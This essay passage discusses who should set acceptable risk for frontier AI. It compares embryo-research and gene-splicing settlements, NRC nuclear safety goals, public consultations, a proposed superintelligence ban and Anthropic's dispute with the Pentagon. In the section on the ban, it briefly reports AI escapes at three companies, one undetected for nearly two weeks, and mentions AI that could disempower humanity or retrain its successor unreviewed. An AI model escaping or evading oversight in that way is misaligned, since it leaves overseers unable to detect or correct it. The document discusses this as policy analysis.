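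None of the groups that drafted these rules represented the public. Ministers picked Warnock's committee, Berg picked the scientists at Asilomar, and Cambridge's seven-person board was too small to reflect the whole city. Elected politicians made the final decision in Britain and Cambridge, which answers much of this objection but not all of it, because whoever drafts a proposal shapes the vote. In 1990 MPs chose mainly between a ban on embryo research and a 14-day limit, but the committee could have proposed a limit of 10 or 20 days.

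Opponents who never agreed are the hardest case for a political settlement. Many religious campaigners still think embryo research is gravely wrong, and opponents of the 1990 Act later challenged parts of the regime in court. Under a political settlement, they can keep their views as long as they pursue their case through courts and elections, which they have done. The Act makes this easier by letting them refuse to take part. But embryos have no such choice, so people who regard them as persons may think that respecting the vote is too much to ask.

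### Why the settlements lasted

The 14-day rule survived for decades partly because it barely restricted scientists' work. When Parliament set the limit, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Researchers did not reach 13 days until 2016, according to BioNews' *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*.

Now that scientists can grow embryos to the 14-day limit, they have asked to extend it. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days, which would let scientists study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Researchers who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a limit for each project, up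 to that maximum, and the HFEA would enforce it. The council drew on a UK-wide public dialogue, described in Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025). Participants wanted a clear limit set in law and continued oversight.

Opponents can object that a limit never restrained anyone if it moves as soon as science reaches it. Gutmann and Thompson would reply that reconsidering a decision is legitimate if those proposing the change argue for it openly. Their reply has some force, because British scientists must still stop at day 14 unless Parliament votes to change the limit. But the proposed limit falls after the primitive streak appears, so its supporters need a new moral argument as well as a list of medical benefits.

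Gene splicing was lucky in a different way, because none of the feared epidemics happened. Fredrickson rightly argues that this should not affect how we judge what the scientists did in 1975, since they could not have known it. But it helps explain why the public stayed calm afterwards. If an organism had escaped from a Harvard laboratory and killed someone, Cambridge's settlement could have ended, however carefully the citizens' board had listened.

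Regulators in both cases could also find the people they had to regulate. Embryo researchers relied on IVF clinics for embryos, and each British project needed a licence. Most early gene splicing took place in universities that depended on federal grants and published their results. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated in a few organisations, but they pay for their own research and can keep it secret. They also move much faster. Britain took eight years from appointing Warnock's committee to passing the Act, twice as long as ChatGPT has been available to the public.

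## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable

Britain's Parliament decided how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, but no public body has made a comparable decision for frontier AI. Under Commitment 4 of the EU's Code of Practice, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the laws in California and New York set no limit. Acceptable risk is the level at which a developer or a society decides to go ahead. Technical experts are qualified to make only one of the two judgements needed to choose that level.

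### How likely a harm is, and whether the chance is worth taking

Suppose a new model would speed up medical research and save 2,000 lives a year. Each year there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that it helps somebody carry out an attack that kills a million people. On average, the attack would kill 100 people a year, a twentieth of the number the model saves.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is the right figure is a factual question, and better tests could change the answer. But two people who both accept the figure may still disagree about releasing the model, and no test of the model could show which of them is right. One compares the lives saved with the lives lost and supports release. The other objects that the patients get the medicines while strangers who never agreed to the danger bear it. She may also think that losing a million people in a week is worse than losing the same number over 10,000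 years, because a country might not recover.

When a company calls a risk "acceptable", outsiders can't tell whether it thinks the danger is tiny or thinks a considerable danger is worth accepting for the sake of the product.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, has published a number for how much risk is acceptable. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident prompted the NRC to develop safety goals (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The NRC issued a first version in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted the final version in 1986.

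The NRC set two numerical objectives. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

In a typical year, about 5 in every 10,000 Americans die in accidents. The plant is allowed to add one-thousandth of that risk for people living nearby, or 1 in 2 million a year. If 2,000 people live close to the plant, about one of them will die in an accident each year, and the plant is allowed to add one death every thousand years. Cancer kills about 2 in every 1,000 people a year, or 100 among 50,000 people in the wider area, and the plant is allowed to add one cancer death every ten years.

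Engineers can turn this into a target for the reactor. If a severe accident would promptly kill 1 in 20 of the people close by, such an accident must happen no more than once in 100,000 years, because 1 in 20 multiplied by 1 in 100,000 gives 1 in 2 million.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose the figure of 0.1 per cent after public comments and workshops, rather than calculating it. Many industry commenters thought 1 per cent more appropriate, which would have let a plant impose ten times the risk on its neighbours. The commissioners are not elected, but the president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can overrule them. The figure is public, and anyone who disagrees with it knows who is responsible.

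The NRC's goals are a policy statement. They have influenced its regulations and its guidance on when to make plants improve their equipment, but nobody can fine a utility for missing them. According to the NRC, they also leave out the environment, workers and "safeguards matters", meaning protection against theft and sabotage. That last gap would be serious in AI, where many of the worst scenarios involve deliberate misuse of a model.

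### Why the calculation is harder for AI

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Many of these parts have long records, but the estimates can still be unstable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) describes two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After recalculating, they put it at only twice as likely.

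Nobody has a list of parts or a record of failures from which to calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over 78 years, those figures come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year.

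Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the risk that it happens. The nuclear rule for prompt deaths would therefore allow a 1-in-2-million chance of extinction each year. The superforecasters' estimate is about 100 times that limit, and the experts' is nearly 800 times. Although the two estimates differ by a factor of eight, anyone who accepts the nuclear rule and either estimate must conclude that the risk is unacceptable.

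Many people would accept neither. The forecasters had no past cases to learn from, and they answered before ChatGPT came out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in 2024 that probabilities of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. Someone who puts the yearly chance at one in a billion will think AI easily passes the nuclear test, and no experiment available today would make her change her mind.

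Borrowing the nuclear rule would also mean deciding what the limit applies to. Suppose the rule allowed each new model a 1-in-2-million risk of catastrophe. If five developers each released four models a year, the combined risk could reach 1 in 100,000 a year. A limit for the whole industry would cap the total, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among competing companies.

Comparing benefits is harder too. The NRC also wanted nuclear power to be no more dangerous than other practical ways to generate electricity, and a regulator can estimate how many people coal kills. A frontier model that might find new medicines has no obvious substitute apart from slower research or a less capable model.

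These difficulties are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they don't give companies a better claim to choose it than the public has.

### Asking the public

AI companies have run several exercises to find out what people want from their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot, an experiment they called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements and added 1,127 of their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained an experimental model to follow them. About half of the principles overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written itself. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well on other tests.

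OpenAI paid other people to design the procedures. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said from the start that the experiments were not meant to bind the company, at least for the time being. It later set up a team to build on the work. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people on the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some of the passages where they disagreed with the document.

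In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran Meta's community forum on generative AI as a deliberative poll. The organisers surveyed 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, gave them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then surveyed them again. The second survey measured what people thought after considering the subject, which an ordinary poll can't do. In 2025, the lab began a similar forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal.

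Governments have tried this too. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss what Europe should do about AI.

| Exercise | Who took part | Who set the topic | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and its partner | Anthropic added one principle, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3 |
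| Democratic inputs, 2023 | Volunteers in ten funded projects | OpenAI and the grant winners | A new team at OpenAI |
| Community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta, with Stanford | Advice to Meta |
| Citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 residents of Belgium | The Belgian government | Advice to politicians |

None of the companies in the table was bound by the public's answers. They also mostly asked how a chatbot should talk to its users. Ordinary people can judge that well, but it is a very different question from how large a chance of catastrophe is worth taking. A company that picks the topic can consult the public sincerely for years without asking whether it should build the model at all.

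The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was much smaller than most of these exercises but had far more effect, because the city council had asked it a question the council had to decide. A legislature could do the same for AI. It could choose the question, give a randomly selected panel the right to hear evidence from inside the companies, and commit to voting on the panel's recommendations by a fixed date.

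### What AI developers expect and what the public expects

Decisions about risk also depend on the benefits people expect. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of American adults with those of staff at Anthropic, which published the study. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August.

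| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |
| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the last row by entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. An economy that kept growing at 5.4 per cent a year would double in about 13 years, or in under four and a half at 17.1 per cent.

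In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues' evidence therefore suggests that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how the economy works.

Staff at an AI company see new models earlier and use them more than the public does, so they may well be closer to the truth about what AI will do. But people who expect little from AI seldom apply for jobs there, and staff who own shares have a reason to be hopeful. Consent is a problem in either case. If the staff are right, most Americans are forming their views about a much less powerful technology than the one coming. Otherwise, the company may be taking risks for benefits that will not arrive.

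Neither group was asked what chance of disaster it would accept. An earlier survey provides a little more evidence of what people want. Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48 per cent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64 per cent, and ranked first in every state. Dependence on AI for thinking came second, at 56 per cent. Neither fear is among the four risks the Code names, so a public body that set the agenda might start with quite different concerns from those of the drafters.

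LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. More than 70 per cent of all respondents, and 68 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to have a role in regulating AI.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to decide permanently how much AI risk is acceptable. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026, would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models.

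*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes two kinds of prohibited AI. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second is AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it.

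The sponsors' case rests heavily on events of the summer. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its own. It also quotes the three companies' past promises to stop if they could not proceed safely, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. The race between Alder and Birch gives this argument some force, since a ban on every American developer removes the fear of losing to a domestic rival. A ban also suits a harm that nobody could compensate for or reverse, because a society that could not correct its mistake has reason to demand strong evidence of safety before it starts.

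The weakest part of the bill is its first definition of superintelligence, which does not say whose performance a system has to match. If the standard is an average adult, today's models probably qualify already, since they write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions at least as well as most people. The magazine Reason made this objection in the title of a November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. If the standard is the best human experts in every field, the ban might start to apply too late. The second definition, which covers systems that could disempower humanity, avoids this problem, but nobody knows how to test safely whether a system could do that.

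The pause could also last much longer than its supporters intend, because it would end only when the new agency is running and has made its rules. Federal agencies took ten years to agree on common rules for human research, a job meant to take 180 days. If the medicines in the earlier example are real, delay would also harm the people who need them. Foreign developers would not have to pause, although the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

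Casar has since prioritized a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In November he called it a priority for the next Congress, according to the same Reason article. Such a ban targets a process rather than a level of intelligence, so it would not outlaw an existing chatbot for its intelligence. The law would still have to define how much AI involvement is allowed. An engineer who asks a model to check her training code is using AI to improve AI. At the other extreme, a model might design the experiments, choose among the results and train its successor with nobody reviewing the work. A legislature could require human approval at particular steps, or limit the speed of the process, as Amodei has proposed. Enforcing either rule would require inspectors inside the company.

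Neither proposal had become law by early December. When Sanders announced the broader one, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, but that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon already agreed in opposing data centres. An earlier Sanders bill, for a moratorium on new data centres, went to a Senate committee in March (U.S. Senate, 2026).

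The midterm elections of 3 November decide who will consider the next version. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the new members take their seats in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. A new law would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The elections give representatives the authority to decide how much AI risk is acceptable, but the results aren't a verdict on that question, because voters were choosing between candidates who differed on taxes, immigration and much else.

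In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the assumption behind much of this debate that only the technology matters. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. In their view, company executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and critics who concentrate on slowing AI down both make the mistake of considering only the technology.

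Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. Their case is persuasive for cyberattacks. If hospitals keep offline backups and software companies repair flaws within hours, the same model can do much less damage, and the public may reasonably accept a more capable one. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, in which case restricting a few leading companies would not be enough.

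They take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt that it is close. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which matters because the next model can make such results out of date. Resilience also helps less against a catastrophe from which there is no recovery, which is the kind the ban's supporters have in mind. A government could act on both views by paying for better defences now and deciding in advance which test results would lead it to restrict self-improvement.

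### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Someone also has to decide which uses of an existing model are too dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic and the American government went to court over which of them could make that decision.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened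 next.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk.

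Hegseth's department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August Judge Lin, in California, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access the software after delivering it.

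Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the other case the opposite way, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas upheld the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

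The judges disagreed about how much an AI model's unpredictability matters. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao suggested that an unpredictable model from a vendor the government did not trust was reason enough to see a risk. Judge Lin reasoned that unpredictability could not justify singling out Anthropic, because every model is unpredictable. Opinions also differ on whether the government punished speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) presents the designation as a response to Anthropic's rejection of contract terms.

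On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

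The government's supporters have a reasonable point that voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations. A general who doesn't know whether a contract permits a mission is in a bad position. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a mission, could not see how the department used the model, and had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

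The two sides agreed on more than the lawsuits suggest. Judge Lin accepted that the department could buy AI from anyone it liked, and Thayer accepts that a company can refuse to sell. The legal dispute is whether the government may go further and shut out a company for insisting on its own terms. Lawfare argues that the government doesn't need to, since ordinary procurement law already lets it drop a vendor.

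The department's freedom to change vendors has both benefits and drawbacks for the public. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company that bars its own model from autonomous weapons by contract therefore can't stop the army from using another supplier's model in them. Employees of OpenAI and Google personally supported Anthropic in court, which suggests that the norm has some support in the profession, but their employers could still take the work. "All lawful uses" is a good rule if legislators have decided what should be lawful, but where Congress has not yet considered what AI can do, the rule leaves that decision to whoever signs the contract.

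### Objections to a public decision

Public deliberation is slow, and the eight years Britain spent deliberating about embryos would be far too long for AI. But the Cambridge board reported in four months while the council held back the riskiest experiments. A legislature could copy that arrangement by setting a temporary limit that expires when the panel reports. The question of how much risk is acceptable also changes more slowly than the technology. The NRC's figure of 0.1 per cent dates from 1986 and has outlasted many of the methods engineers then used to estimate risk. A decision about the tolerable chance of a catastrophe could similarly outlast several generations of models while officials revised the tests.

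Critics also say that the public doesn't know enough. The expectations survey supports them if Anthropic's staff are right about the next few years. But members of the Cambridge board knew nothing about gene splicing when they started, and they learned enough to propose sensible safeguards. An AI panel would also need the power to demand documents and question staff, because frontier developers could otherwise keep their results secret. Experts could give the panel a range of estimates for each danger and say how confident they were in each estimate, and the members would then decide how much risk to accept.

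Lobbying is a more serious objection to elections than to panels. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours regulation. Donors have little to offer randomly selected panel members, who have no campaigns to pay for and leave when the panel's work is done. A company could still influence the briefing material or the choice of experts, or lobby the legislators who receive the report. Publishing all the evidence, which Warnock's committee failed to do, would make such influence easier to detect.

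The hardest objection to answer is that one country's decision about AI risk also affects people elsewhere. If an American model helped someone start a pandemic, people in Kenya and Indonesia would die too, and they have no vote in American elections. A national limit could also push development towards countries without one. Few countries have companies that can build frontier models, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger. The EU has some influence over foreign developers because they want to sell in its market, but most countries' markets are too small to give them similar influence.

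The United Nations has begun to give those countries a hearing. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly dialogue where governments discuss policy. This keeps the scientific assessment separate from the policy debate, but neither body can set binding limits on developers.
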